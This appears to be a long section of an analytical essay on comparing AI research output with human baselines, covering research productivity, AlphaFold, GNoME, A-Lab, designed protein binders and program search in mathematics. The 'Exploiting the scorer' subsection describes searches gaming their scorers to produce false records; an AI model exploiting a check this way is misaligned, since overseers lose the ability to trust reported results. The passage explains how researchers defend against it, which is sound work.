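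The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones cited above) proposed a different explanation, the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, each new researcher has to learn more before making a discovery. Researchers can save time by specializing, but then they need larger teams to cover the same range of knowledge. Consistent with this explanation, he found that inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent and that research teams had grown.

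Physics shows a similar pattern. Young physicists made many of the great discoveries of the 1920s and 1930s, but the mean age for Nobel-winning work done since 1980 is 48. Academic careers may explain part of this, since a senior colleague may get the credit for work by a scientist who has no laboratory. The Astral Codex Ten post gives a rough guess that about a quarter of such trends come from the politics of science and the rest from depletion and distance, but it has no data that could separate these causes.

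AI may relieve the burden of knowledge, because a developer can train a model once and run many copies, whereas every human specialist has to learn the field from the beginning. AI can't replenish the easy ideas that people have already found, but it might find ideas they missed that are easy for AI and too hard for people.

Research productivity might also fall because of changes in who becomes a researcher. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, cite work on this by the economists Ekerdt and Wu. When research expands quickly, it draws in people who would previously have done other jobs and who may be less suited to research. Average output per researcher then falls temporarily, even if ideas are as plentiful as before.

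### Percentages or absolute amounts

In *Should-Read*, a short comment on Bloom and colleagues' working paper, DeLong (2017) accepted that progress was getting harder by their definition but asked, "why should that be the benchmark?" If a field improves by the same absolute amount every year with the same number of researchers, its percentage growth falls, and so does its measured research productivity. It would be odd to say that those researchers were getting worse at their jobs. Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point about wording, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

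The objection matters far more in some fields than in others. One can test it by asking how much each researcher adds in absolute terms:

- For computer chips it reverses the result. The number of transistors per chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while effort rose 18-fold, so the number of transistors that each researcher added per year rose more than 100,000-fold.
- For crops it makes little difference. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so switching to absolute amounts removes at most a factor of about two. Research productivity for corn fell at least 12-fold.
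- For the US economy it shrinks the decline without removing it. Total factor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year, which makes it roughly three times as high as in the 1930s. The 41-fold decline becomes a decline of a little over tenfold.

The figures for new drugs use counts of approvals rather than percentage growth, much as discovery throughput uses counts of results. Even so, approvals per unit of effort fell by a factor of five between 1970 and 2014. So DeLong was right that the measure is a choice, but in most of these fields a different measure would still show a decline.

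### Patents and citations

Fort and colleagues make the more serious criticism that Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from economic growth, which also depends on regulation, competition and much else. Ideas could be as easy to find as ever while something else holds growth back. To test this, Fort's team linked US patents to Census Bureau records of private firms from 1977 onwards, then examined separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

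They found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the 2010s. Citations per dollar also rose, as did "breakthrough" patents per dollar (those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones). Among listed companies alone, the group that Bloom and colleagues had used, patents per dollar fell. The results differ partly because patenting had moved towards smaller firms and away from manufacturing. Manufacturers' share of patents dropped from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s.

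The link between firms' patents and their growth has strengthened, whereas one would expect it to weaken if firms were now patenting more trivial ideas. In 1977–82, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster tended to have sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster, and by 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because a patent can also help a firm by keeping competitors out, which does nothing for the wider economy. The authors also warn that patents cover only some ideas and that the unpatented ones may have become scarcer.

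The study weakens the case that ideas are getting harder to find across the whole economy, where many things affect growth. It weakens the evidence from studies of crops and drugs much less, because they measure a physical or medical result directly. Weather and pests could in principle explain the crop results, but an OECD review reports a wider slowdown in US agricultural technology that is hard to attribute to either.

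Fort's team also found that a firm's patents increase less than proportionally with its R&D. Their estimates imply that doubling a firm's R&D was associated with about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 40% more in the 2010s. These estimates describe a correlation within firms and may not apply to AI, but they are a reason not to assume that doubling research effort will double the results.

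A separate dispute is about citations. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk looked at whether later authors who cite a paper also cite the work it drew on. If they don't, the paper has displaced its predecessors and gets a high "disruptiveness" score. Average scores fell steeply after 1945. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of the fall was a data error, because databases list no references for many older papers and a paper without references automatically gets the top score. Park's team has defended the finding. Until this is settled, disruptiveness scores are a poor basis for comparing AI with people.

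### Harder ideas without stagnation

Even if ideas are getting harder to find, growth need not stop. Crawford points out that growth depends on the balance between how hard ideas are to find and the effort and skill that go into finding them. In the US, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year while research effort grew by 4.3%, so the growth rate shrank by only 0.8% a year.

Crawford's essay quotes a calculation by the economist Paul Romer showing that growth must have sped up at some point. If income per person was $40,000 in the year 2000 and had always grown by 2% a year, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000, too little to survive on. In *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, Crawford concludes that people have generally become better at finding ideas faster than ideas have become harder to find, and that the slower growth of the last fifty years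 is an exception.

That history is encouraging, but human research effort can't keep doubling indefinitely. If one worker in a hundred did research today and the workforce stayed the same size, six doublings would make 64 in every hundred workers researchers. A seventh would require a larger population or machines.

### Choosing the human baseline

Comparing an AI system's throughput with that of humans requires deciding whom to count. Fort's results show that this choice can reverse a trend, since patents per dollar fell among listed firms but rose among all firms. The choice of countries also matters. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues count researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and find 3.4 times as many in 2015 as in 1981. Adding China and Russia gives a 1.9-fold rise from 1994 to 2015. For most scientific questions, a worldwide baseline is sensible because a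 result is new only once, whichever country it comes from, and both people and AI systems can build on it.

The baseline should also include only effort spent on the kind of result being measured. An AI system that solves Erdős problems should not be compared with all the world's mathematicians, since many of those problems had never received serious attention. If nobody recorded how much time people spent on a problem, it is better to say so than to count the years it stayed open as years of work.

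The choice of years can matter as much. Research productivity for new drugs had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but recovered enough that the overall decline by 2014 was only fivefold. A 2007 baseline would therefore put human productivity at less than half its 2014 level. A long average smooths out such swings but can be out of date. If effort is constant and its yield falls by 5% a year, a ten-year average is about 30% higher than the rate at the end of the decade. Fitting a trend and extending it to the present avoids this problem if the trend was reasonably steady.

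The hardest choice is what to do about people who use AI. Take the invented field from earlier, in which AI systems produce 240 verified new results a year and people produce 600. Suppose that people now use AI as an assistant and their output rises to 900. The possible comparisons are:

| Comparison | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone against people before AI | 240 ÷ 600 | 0.40 |
| AI alone against people with AI | 240 ÷ 900 | 0.27 |
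| The whole field now against the field before AI | 1,140 ÷ 600 | 1.90 |

The throughput ratio falls as AI becomes more useful to human researchers if the baseline includes people who use it. The ratio is useful for measuring how much AI does by itself, but it's a bad guide to how much AI has changed the field. Comparing AI only with people who still work without it is no better, because those people may differ from their colleagues in age, subject or ability, and their number will shrink as more researchers adopt AI.

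For most purposes, the best human baseline is the trend from the last years before AI use became common, extended forward and labelled as an estimate. The cut-off differs between fields. For the Erdős problems, it should come before October 2025, when AI tools began to change the status of many problems to "solved".

Spending on AI also makes research effort harder to measure. Bloom and colleagues' method divides all R&D spending by the skilled wage, so it would count computing costs as if they were salaries. If a laboratory spends $1 million on AI and the wage is $100,000, its measured effort rises by ten researchers. If the AI does the work of thirty researchers, the work of the other twenty will be counted as higher research productivity, and ideas in that field will seem to have become easier to find. Recording computing costs separately from human salaries lets readers see where such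 a gain came from.

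## Comparing predicted proteins and materials with laboratory output

In biology and materials science, AI systems have produced millions of predictions, while laboratories still produce measurements more or less one at a time. A prediction and a measurement are different kinds of result, so the ratio of their counts, though enormous, is not a throughput ratio. It is still informative if one recalculates it without the predictions that are unreliable or nearly identical to others.

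### How AlphaFold works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The sequence is easy to read, but measuring the shape usually means growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it, or freezing the protein and imaging it with an electron microscope (cryo-EM). Either method can take months or years.

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold 2, the version behind the public database of predictions, works in these steps:

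1. The user supplies the sequence.
2. The program searches databases for similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein.
3. It can also look up measured structures of related proteins to use as templates.
4. A neural network passes information back and forth between the aligned sequences and a table with an entry for every pair of positions.
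5. Another part of the network turns the result into coordinates for the atoms. The program runs the whole network several times, feeding each prediction into the next round.
6. The output is a set of coordinates, a confidence score for each amino acid, and an estimate of the error in the relative position of each pair.

Google DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where laboratories deposit measured structures. The predicted structures in this comparison therefore depended on the measured ones.

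The confidence score, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how well the prediction would agree with a measured structure on a test called lDDT. For one amino acid, the test uses the distances to all its neighbours within 15 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). It measures the share of those distances that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and the score is the average of the four shares. If they are 40%, 70%, 90% and 100%, the score is 75.

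This test requires a measured structure, so AlphaFold estimates the score for proteins that have none. *Fold or flop*, a study of prediction quality, explains that part of the network was trained to predict the lDDT scores of structures whose true shape was known. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* compares these predicted scores, called pLDDT, with the true scores for 10,215 recently measured chains and finds them well calibrated on average. But pLDDT describes only local accuracy, so two halves of a protein can both score above 90 and still be at the wrong angle to each other.

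The best-known test of AlphaFold 2 was CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind competition held every two years. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organizers typically give out sequences whose structures laboratories have just solved or are about to solve, but have not released, and allow three weeks for predictions. They choose targets that are harder than average. AlphaFold's median error in backbone position was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

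CASP14 tested AlphaFold on fewer than a hundred proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* extends the test to a large sample of structures that laboratories deposited after the training data ended, and finds similar accuracy. This is good evidence about the average prediction, but no one has checked most of the individual predictions in the database. The grade of verification therefore applies to the method, whereas in mathematics each result has its own grade. The confidence score is the only guide to whether a particular prediction is right.

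### From 214 million structures to 2.3 million

The AlphaFold database opened in 2021 with about 360,000 predictions and grew to more than 200 million within about a year. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, the paper that introduced it, says that the Protein Data Bank at the time held just over 180,000 structures of about 55,000 distinct proteins. Laboratories had taken half a century to determine those structures and were adding about 14,000 a year. In its year of fastest growth, AlphaFold therefore produced roughly 14,000 predictions for each new structure measured in a laboratory.

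That pace could not last because AlphaFold soon had few known protein sequences left to work on. The UniProt archive contained almost 220 million in 2021, and further growth depended on people finding new ones. According to the AI podcast Latent.Space, the research organization Biohub has since announced 1.1 billion predicted structures, about five times as many as AlphaFold's database contains. This raises the number of predictions per measured protein fivefold, even if laboratories measure nothing new and the predictions are no more accurate.

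A better comparison starts by excluding unreliable predictions. AlphaFold's developers treat a pLDDT above 90 as high confidence and 70 to 90 as intermediate, and advise users to disregard coordinates that score below 50. *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold* gives the shares for the amino acids in human proteins: 39% score above 90, 24% from 70 to 90, 10% from 50 to 70, and 27% below 50. Some of the scores below 50 are informative, since 78% of the amino acids in regions that other software classes as disordered score that low. These regions may have no fixed shape to discover.

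The second step is to group near-duplicates, because evolution has produced many versions of the same protein. *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe* sorts the database's 214 million structures by shape and finds 2.30 million groups with at least two members. *Exploring the protein universe with distant similarity detection methods* groups proteins by sequence instead, putting those that share at least half their sequence together, and finds about 54 million groups.

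| Predictions counted | Number | Per measured protein |
|---|---|---|
| All | 214 million | 3,900 |
| Intermediate or high confidence | 135 million | 2,500 |
| High confidence only | 83 million | 1,500 |
| One per group of similar sequences | 54 million | 980 |
| One per group of similar shapes | 2.3 million | 42 |
| One per group of similar shapes without annotation | 0.7 million | 13 |

The confidence rows apply the shares for human proteins to the whole database. This is only roughly accurate, because many of the other proteins come from bacteria and have fewer disordered regions. The grouped rows start again from the full database, with no confidence cut-off.

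Removing duplicates by grouping proteins by shape cuts the ratio by a factor of more than 90, whereas keeping only high-confidence predictions cuts it by a factor of about 2.6. The last row gives the number of groups in which no member had an annotation, so their shapes are probably new to biologists. These make up 31% of the groups but contain only 4% of the proteins.

Even 42 isn't a like-for-like figure. Many of the 55,000 measured proteins are related, and grouping them by shape as well would raise the ratio. The AI count also leaves out predicted shapes that resemble nothing else, which makes it too low, although many of those predictions are unreliable. But some of the 2.3 million groups contain a protein that a laboratory had already measured, so they aren't new. A fair ratio would require grouping both collections together and crediting the laboratories with every group that contains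 a measured protein.

### Predictions against experimental maps

An X-ray experiment produces a map of where the electrons are, and a scientist then fits a model of the protein's structure to the map. Comparing a prediction with the map is a stricter test than comparing it with the finished model, because the map depends on fewer human choices.

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold predictions with maps they had prepared without using the models that laboratories had deposited. The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the deposited models. Even some very confident predictions had a distorted overall shape or a wrong local detail. Terwilliger and colleagues concluded that predictions speed up experiments but do not replace them.

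The size of the error also depends on the kind of experiment. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* reports a median difference of 1.0 ångström between predictions and deposited crystal structures, and 2.5 ångströms for cryo-EM structures. When AlphaFold predicted again using a model rebuilt from the experimental map, the differences fell to 0.7 and 1.6 ångströms. An error of an ångström or two can matter a great deal when designing a drug to fit a protein's pocket, though it matters little for identifying the protein's family.

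AlphaFold's clearest contribution to laboratory output is probably in helping crystallographers determine structures. X-ray detectors record the strength of the scattered rays but not their phase, which is also needed to calculate the structure. Crystallographers can recover the phase by computer if they start with a good enough guess at the structure. Otherwise they need extra experiments. *AlphaFold two years on*, a review, describes a test by Terwilliger's team on 215 recent structures that had originally been solved with those extra experiments. With an AlphaFold prediction as the first guess, the computer method worked for 208 of them.

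That test shows that AlphaFold can remove a slow step, but not how many more structures laboratories produce as a result. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Google DeepMind publicized in November 2025, associates use of AlphaFold 2 with an increase of over 40% in researchers' submissions of new experimental structures. This is plausible, though early adopters may be getting more productive anyway. The increase is also far smaller than any number in the table above.

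### A billion years of doctoral work

Demis Hassabis has described the AlphaFold database as the equivalent of about a billion years of doctoral work. This is an estimate of human-equivalent time, the time that skilled people would have needed to produce the same output:

*human-equivalent time = number of results × time a person used to need for each*

A common rule of thumb is that determining one protein structure could take a student's whole doctorate. At five years each, 200 million structures would take a billion years of student work.

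The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that every structure takes as long to determine as the first in its protein family. Later structures are usually much easier, partly because the first serves as the initial guess when recovering the phase. If only one protein in each of the 2.3 million groups takes five years and the others take almost no time, the total is 11.5 million years. Counting only the groups without annotation gives about 3.6 million years. This is lower than the original estimate by a factor of nearly 300, and it still counts a prediction as equal to a measurement.

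The calculation can also use the pace of the whole field. At 14,000 deposits a year, laboratories would need about 160 years to measure one protein in each group, assuming they never measured the same group twice. That is still a very large saving of time, and it is much easier to interpret than a billion years.

A more basic weakness of human-equivalent time is that it counts the time people would have needed to produce a result, even if they would never have done the work. Biologists would not have spent 200 million doctorates on protein structures. They would have picked the most useful proteins and left the rest. The measure works better for jobs that people would have done anyway, such as the extra experiments in Terwilliger's test. If someone recorded how long those took, multiplying by 208 would give a reasonable estimate of the time AlphaFold could have saved.

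### GNoME's crystals and the 800 years

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that a system called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), who wrote the announcement, called this "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

GNoME searches for stable inorganic crystals. A crystal is stable if no other compound or mixture of compounds with the same elements in the same proportions has lower energy; otherwise, it may decompose. The system generates candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and estimates their energy with a neural network. A slower physics calculation, density functional theory, then checks the promising ones, and the results become training data for the next round. This check is also a computer approximation, so a crystal can pass it without anyone having made the material.

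The 2.2 million figure counts crystals that are stable relative to those in the Materials Project, an existing database, according to slides by Aykol (2024) of Google DeepMind. Only about 380,000 remained stable when the new crystals were also compared with one another. Berkeley Lab (2023), which runs the Materials Project, said that these 380,000 would go into its database. By October 2024, Aykol's figure for new stable materials was above 400,000.

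Merchant and Cubuk's figure of 800 years seems to come from the pace of earlier computer searches. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the GNoME paper, counts 20,000 stable crystals from decades of experiments and 48,000 when those searches are included. If the additional 28,000 took about ten years, the pace was 2,800 a year, and 2.2 million crystals would take 786 years. On this reading, the claim compares predictions with predictions, which is fair. But the baseline counts only crystals that were stable against all their known competitors, so the matching GNoME figure is 380,000, which would take about 136 years at the same pace.

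Laboratory output is much smaller. According to Aykol's slides, experimenters had already made 736 of the crystals, about one in 500 of the stable ones. This fraction is not a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. Scientists made the 736 independently of GNoME's predictions, so they are evidence that the method can identify real materials, but they are not GNoME's discoveries. Aykol also cites Miura and colleagues, who did use GNoME's stability estimates to help synthesize new chlorides containing four elements.

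Stability is also an imperfect guide to which materials exist or are useful. The main database of experimentally known inorganic crystals has about 200,000 entries, of which the GNoME paper counts only 20,000 as distinct stable structures. Some of the rest are duplicates, but others are real materials that persist even though a lower-energy alternative exists, as diamond does. There may also be no known way to make a stable crystal.

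In a 2024 review, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the compounds that GNoME predicted to be stable and found little that was at once new, credible and useful. Many were simple variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also objected to calling a compound a "material" when it had no demonstrated function. Google DeepMind stood by the GNoME paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted crystals that other scientists had made. Both sides can be right, because those crystals support the accuracy of the energy calculations, while Cheetham and Seshadri mostly questioned the value of the list.

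### A-Lab's 41 compounds

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, tried to make compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Its software proposed recipes learned from published papers. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then took X-ray measurements, and a program checked whether the sample contained the target. If the yield was too low, the system tried another recipe. In 2023 the team reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71% and an average of 2.4 compounds a day.

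In 2024 Leeman and colleagues challenged A-Lab's identification of its compounds. In many of the predicted crystals, two metals occupy separate positions in a regular pattern. In a real sample, the metals may be distributed at random over the same positions, which can produce a disordered material that chemists already know. Elements such as iron and chromium scatter X-rays very similarly, so the two arrangements are easy to confuse in an automatic analysis. Leeman's team concluded that A-Lab had not shown that it had made any new material.

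A later study, *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, used geometry to search the database of known crystals for earlier versions of the 43 compounds A-Lab reported (36 successes and 7 partial successes). The search took a few seconds and found a close match for every compound. Two of the 43 were already in the database with the same composition. Most of the others differed from a known crystal by a substitution, such as some iron in place of chromium.

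A-Lab's throughput of new compounds therefore depends on what counts as new. If a new composition is enough, removing the two exact matches hardly changes the rate. If the atoms must also have the predicted arrangement, Leeman's analysis reduces the confirmed number to zero. Chemists often count a substituted compound as new, so a close geometric match alone doesn't refute the claim. Leeman's objection is more serious because it concerns whether the samples were what the team said they were.

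Responding to early criticism, Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, said that a person could have analysed the samples better than the software did, and that the aim was to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory can do. That is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did carry out the syntheses, but it does not justify the count. An evaluator could ask human crystallographers to reanalyse a random sample of such results before anyone publishes a rate.

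### Proteins designed by GPT-6

Designed proteins are easier to count, because a laboratory can make and test each design. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced tests of small proteins designed to bind to five human proteins. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. Of those 35, 18 were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA.

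The 10.9% success rate covers only designs that reached the laboratory. GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but a specialized model called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids and two other programs filtered the candidates. A stricter filter can raise the rate even if the proposed designs are no better. For example, if a model proposed 10,000 shapes and the filters kept 322, 35 binders would be 11% of the designs tested but only 0.35% of those proposed.

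Success also depends heavily on the task. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a second round in which the models redesigned parts of antibodies that already bound their targets. It also cites a 19% success rate from the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program. In a similar Anthropic project, Claude designed binders with publicly available tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports success rates of 22% to 35%, depending on the setup. Anthropic also tested its filters on an earlier collection of 3,532 designs.

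| Designs | Number tested | Share that bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, new small proteins | 322 | 10.9% |
| GPT-6 models, redesigned nanobody loops | 182 | 70% |
| GPT-6 models, redesigned antibody fragments | 272 | 66% |
| Claude, new binders | 1,320 | 22–35% |
| Earlier collection of new binders | 3,532 | 11.1% |

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the projects used different targets and tests. NVIDIA reports 63.5% for its own specialized model on one target, PDGFR, but that rate depends as much on the target as on the model. The Claude project is better reported than most. Anthropic published the outcome of every delivered design, including the failures, except for 120 designs for a sixteenth target that clumped together in the test. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories that made the measurements, didn't know which version of Claude had designed which protein.

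Binding is also an early step toward a drug. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on how tightly the proteins bind, whether they have a useful effect or whether they are toxic. Binders should therefore be counted separately from drugs. A count of binders is still more comparable with human output than a count of 200 million predicted structures, because the binders are physical results.

Anthropic gives 10% to 15% as the field's typical rate, but this human baseline already includes work done with AI design programs. GPT-6.2's rate is about the same as that of specialists using specialized software. This is impressive for a general-purpose model, but it doesn't show that binder discovery has become faster.

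That requires knowing how many designs laboratories can test in a year. At GPT-6.2's success rate of 10.9%, finding one binder takes about nine tests, and at 35% it takes about three. Even if every design worked, the same number of tests would yield only about nine times as many binders as GPT-6.2's rate does. Further gains would have to come from more or faster testing, and The Next Web reports that testing still takes weeks, whatever software is used.

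## Counting improved records from program search in mathematics

In program search, a language model proposes programs and an automatic scorer ranks them. The method depends on mathematical problems for which a computer can test a candidate answer in seconds. A success is usually an improved record, such as a denser packing or a tighter bound on a constant. Records are easy to count because they have exact values and dates, but they differ greatly in importance and in how hard people had already tried to beat them.

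### How program search works

The method's first successes on open mathematical problems came from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, described. Other researchers had already used language models to mutate programs, for example to make virtual robots walk further. FunSearch works in these steps:

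1. A person writes the scorer, a short program that takes a candidate solution and returns a number. The person also supplies a starting program, which can be trivial.
2. The system picks two programs from its database, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score.
3. The language model writes a new program to continue the sequence.
4. The scorer runs it. The system discards programs that crash, take too long or give an invalid answer, and stores the rest with their scores.
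5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, up to millions of times.

The database consists of separate groups called islands, so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other approach. Every four hours, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

The model can be wrong most of the time, because the scorer removes its mistakes. But this only works for problems where the scorer is fast and the score improves gradually, so that near misses score higher than hopeless attempts. It also helps if a person can write most of the program in advance and leave only the critical part to the model. Searching for a proof usually doesn't provide a gradual score, since it is unclear how to score a partial proof usefully.

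A scorer can also usually confirm that a result is valid, but not that it is the best possible. If someone produces 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere without overlapping, a computer can check the arrangement, but that check doesn't show that 594 spheres are impossible.

### The cap set problem

The points in the cap set problem are strings of digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one for strings of a given length, called the dimension. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap sets have four, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to dimension six.

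Dimension eight has 6,561 points, far too many to try every combination. The largest known cap set had 496 points and came from combining smaller cap sets in a complicated way. The FunSearch team wrote a simple program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The language model only had to rewrite the function that assigns priorities, and the score was the size of the finished set. The best version produced a cap set of 512 points.

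This record is easy to check because any two points have exactly one third point that completes their line. A computer can work out that third point for each of the 130,816 pairs in the 512-point set and confirm that it isn't in the set, so nobody needs to trust the language model or understand its program.

Finding the record was much harder than checking it. Only four of 140 runs, about 3%, reached 512. Those four runs count as one record, so the compute counted toward it should include all 140 runs.

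The same team also improved a bound on the cap set capacity, which describes how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension. FunSearch first raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read its program, noticed a symmetry and searched only for symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the improvement came after people interpreted the first result. The final bound is closer to assistance than to automation by the definitions used for other AI results.

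### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, rewrites whole files of code and needs thousands of model samples instead of millions. For many problems, it evolves programs that search for a construction rather than output one directly. Each program receives the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One slow call to the language model can start a search through millions of candidates.

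In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tested the system of that name on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) counted 13 problems with improved results and complained that the team had published only those. Without the others, outsiders couldn't tell whether AlphaEvolve had tried the sphere problem only in dimension 11, where it succeeded, or in many dimensions. The team also hadn't published how many attempts, how much computing or how much human time the work took.

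The best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice reduces the count for 4×4 matrices to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues called it the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years.

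The words "in this setting" exclude some older methods. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a mathematics software site, points to a 1970 method by Waksman that takes only 46 multiplications. But it works only if the entries commute, so that *ab* equals *ba*. People multiply large matrices by cutting them into blocks and treating each block as an entry, and blocks generally don't commute.

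A more serious challenge comes from *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026), which credits Kaporin with a 48-multiplication method for complex numbers in 2024, the year before AlphaEvolve. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) also mentions an earlier announcement of a similar result. But Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* names AlphaEvolve's method as the first.

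The two methods seem to be different. Dumas and colleagues converted AlphaEvolve's method into an equivalent one that uses only rational numbers. Moran and colleagues proved that Kaporin's has no equivalent that uses only real numbers, so the two methods cannot be equivalent. If Kaporin's date is right, AlphaEvolve discovered a new algorithm but only tied the record. A count of improved bounds should then exclude this result, but a count of new algorithms could include it.

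The rational version also removed a practical objection from Davis. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so AlphaEvolve's method could need as many as 144 real multiplications for matrices of real numbers.

### The study of 67 problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, November 2025) largely answered Davis's complaint about unreported failures. The team, which included Terence Tao, reported on every problem it had tried, even those it attempted only briefly. The table compares Quanta Magazine's tally for the 67 problems with the results of the first paper.

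| Outcome | First AlphaEvolve paper, more than 50 problems | Later study, 67 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Improved the record | about 20% | 23 (34%) |
| Matched it | about 75% | 36 (54%) |
| Fell short | about 5% | 8 (12%) |

The rise from 20% to 34% doesn't show that AlphaEvolve got better, because the two sets of problems were different. The 67 problems also included some that mathematicians had already solved completely, so no improvement was possible. A meaningful success rate would count only problems where an improvement is still possible, as far as anyone knows.

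Some of the matches also depended on knowing what result was achievable. For one problem about sets of points in a finite grid, AlphaEvolve at first found only constructions much worse than those in the literature. The researchers then told it what size was achievable, but not how to achieve it, and it eventually matched that size. This rediscovery is weak evidence that the system could have set the record when nobody knew what was possible.

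Many of the improvements were small. In the three-dimensional Kakeya problem over finite fields, which asks for the smallest set containing a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve's formula matched the best known one in its two leading terms and improved only a lower-order term. Georgiev and colleagues think the system is good at finding constructions that were within reach but that nobody had had time to look for. They doubt it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

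### Exploiting the scorer

A program search maximizes the score even when the score doesn't measure what the researchers wanted. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon". For example, if a problem requires a function that is never negative, but the scorer tests it at only 1,000 points, the search may find a function that dips below zero between those points and scores better than any valid one.

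Even a tiny scoring tolerance can create a false record. In one popular test problem, the goal is to fit 26 circles in a unit square with the largest sum of radii. If the scorer ignores overlaps of up to one millionth, to allow for rounding, every radius in a valid packing can grow by half a millionth, which raises the sum by 13 millionths. Published results for this problem sometimes differ by only one millionth, so the false gain would look like a clear improvement.

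The best protection is to choose a form of solution that a computer can check completely. AlphaEvolve's matrix experiments rounded every coefficient to an integer or half-integer so the scorer could verify the method exactly. For some inequalities, the candidates are step functions, which are constant on each of many short intervals. The relevant quantity can then reach its maximum only at a finite list of points, so checking those points is enough.

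If no complete check exists, someone should test the final candidate with a separate, stricter program that played no part in the search. A person should also reread the problem's conditions. In a programming competition for graphics processors, a search system produced very fast code partly by storing numbers with less precision. The rules allowed this, so the record was valid. But the organizers warned that it might cause numerical problems in full-scale use, so the code was perhaps not an improvement for every user.

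### TTT-Discover and later records

That code came from TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (January 2026). FunSearch and AlphaEvolve change the prompt without changing the language model. TTT-Discover also trains the model on its own attempts at the problem, favouring changes that lead to the very best solutions over those that raise the average. A run makes 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, 25,600 in total, and costs about $500 with a freely available model.

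One of its records is for Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 1955. The problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups so that the most common difference between a number in one group and a number in the other occurs as few times as possible. As *n* grows, this minimum count divided by *n* approaches a constant. Before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians knew that the constant lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound to 0.380924, and TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876.

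Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe their step as 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. That matches the figures above, but the first AlphaEvolve paper gives the old human record as 0.380926, which would make the ratio 24. Calculating a reliable ratio between steps this small requires figures with more decimal places.

As a control, the team let the same model make 25,600 independent attempts without any training. The best reached 0.380906, which also beat AlphaEvolve, so more than a third of TTT-Discover's gain could have come from sampling alone. On the other mathematical problems, TTT-Discover improved the bound in one inequality, fell short in another and matched the record for packing circles.

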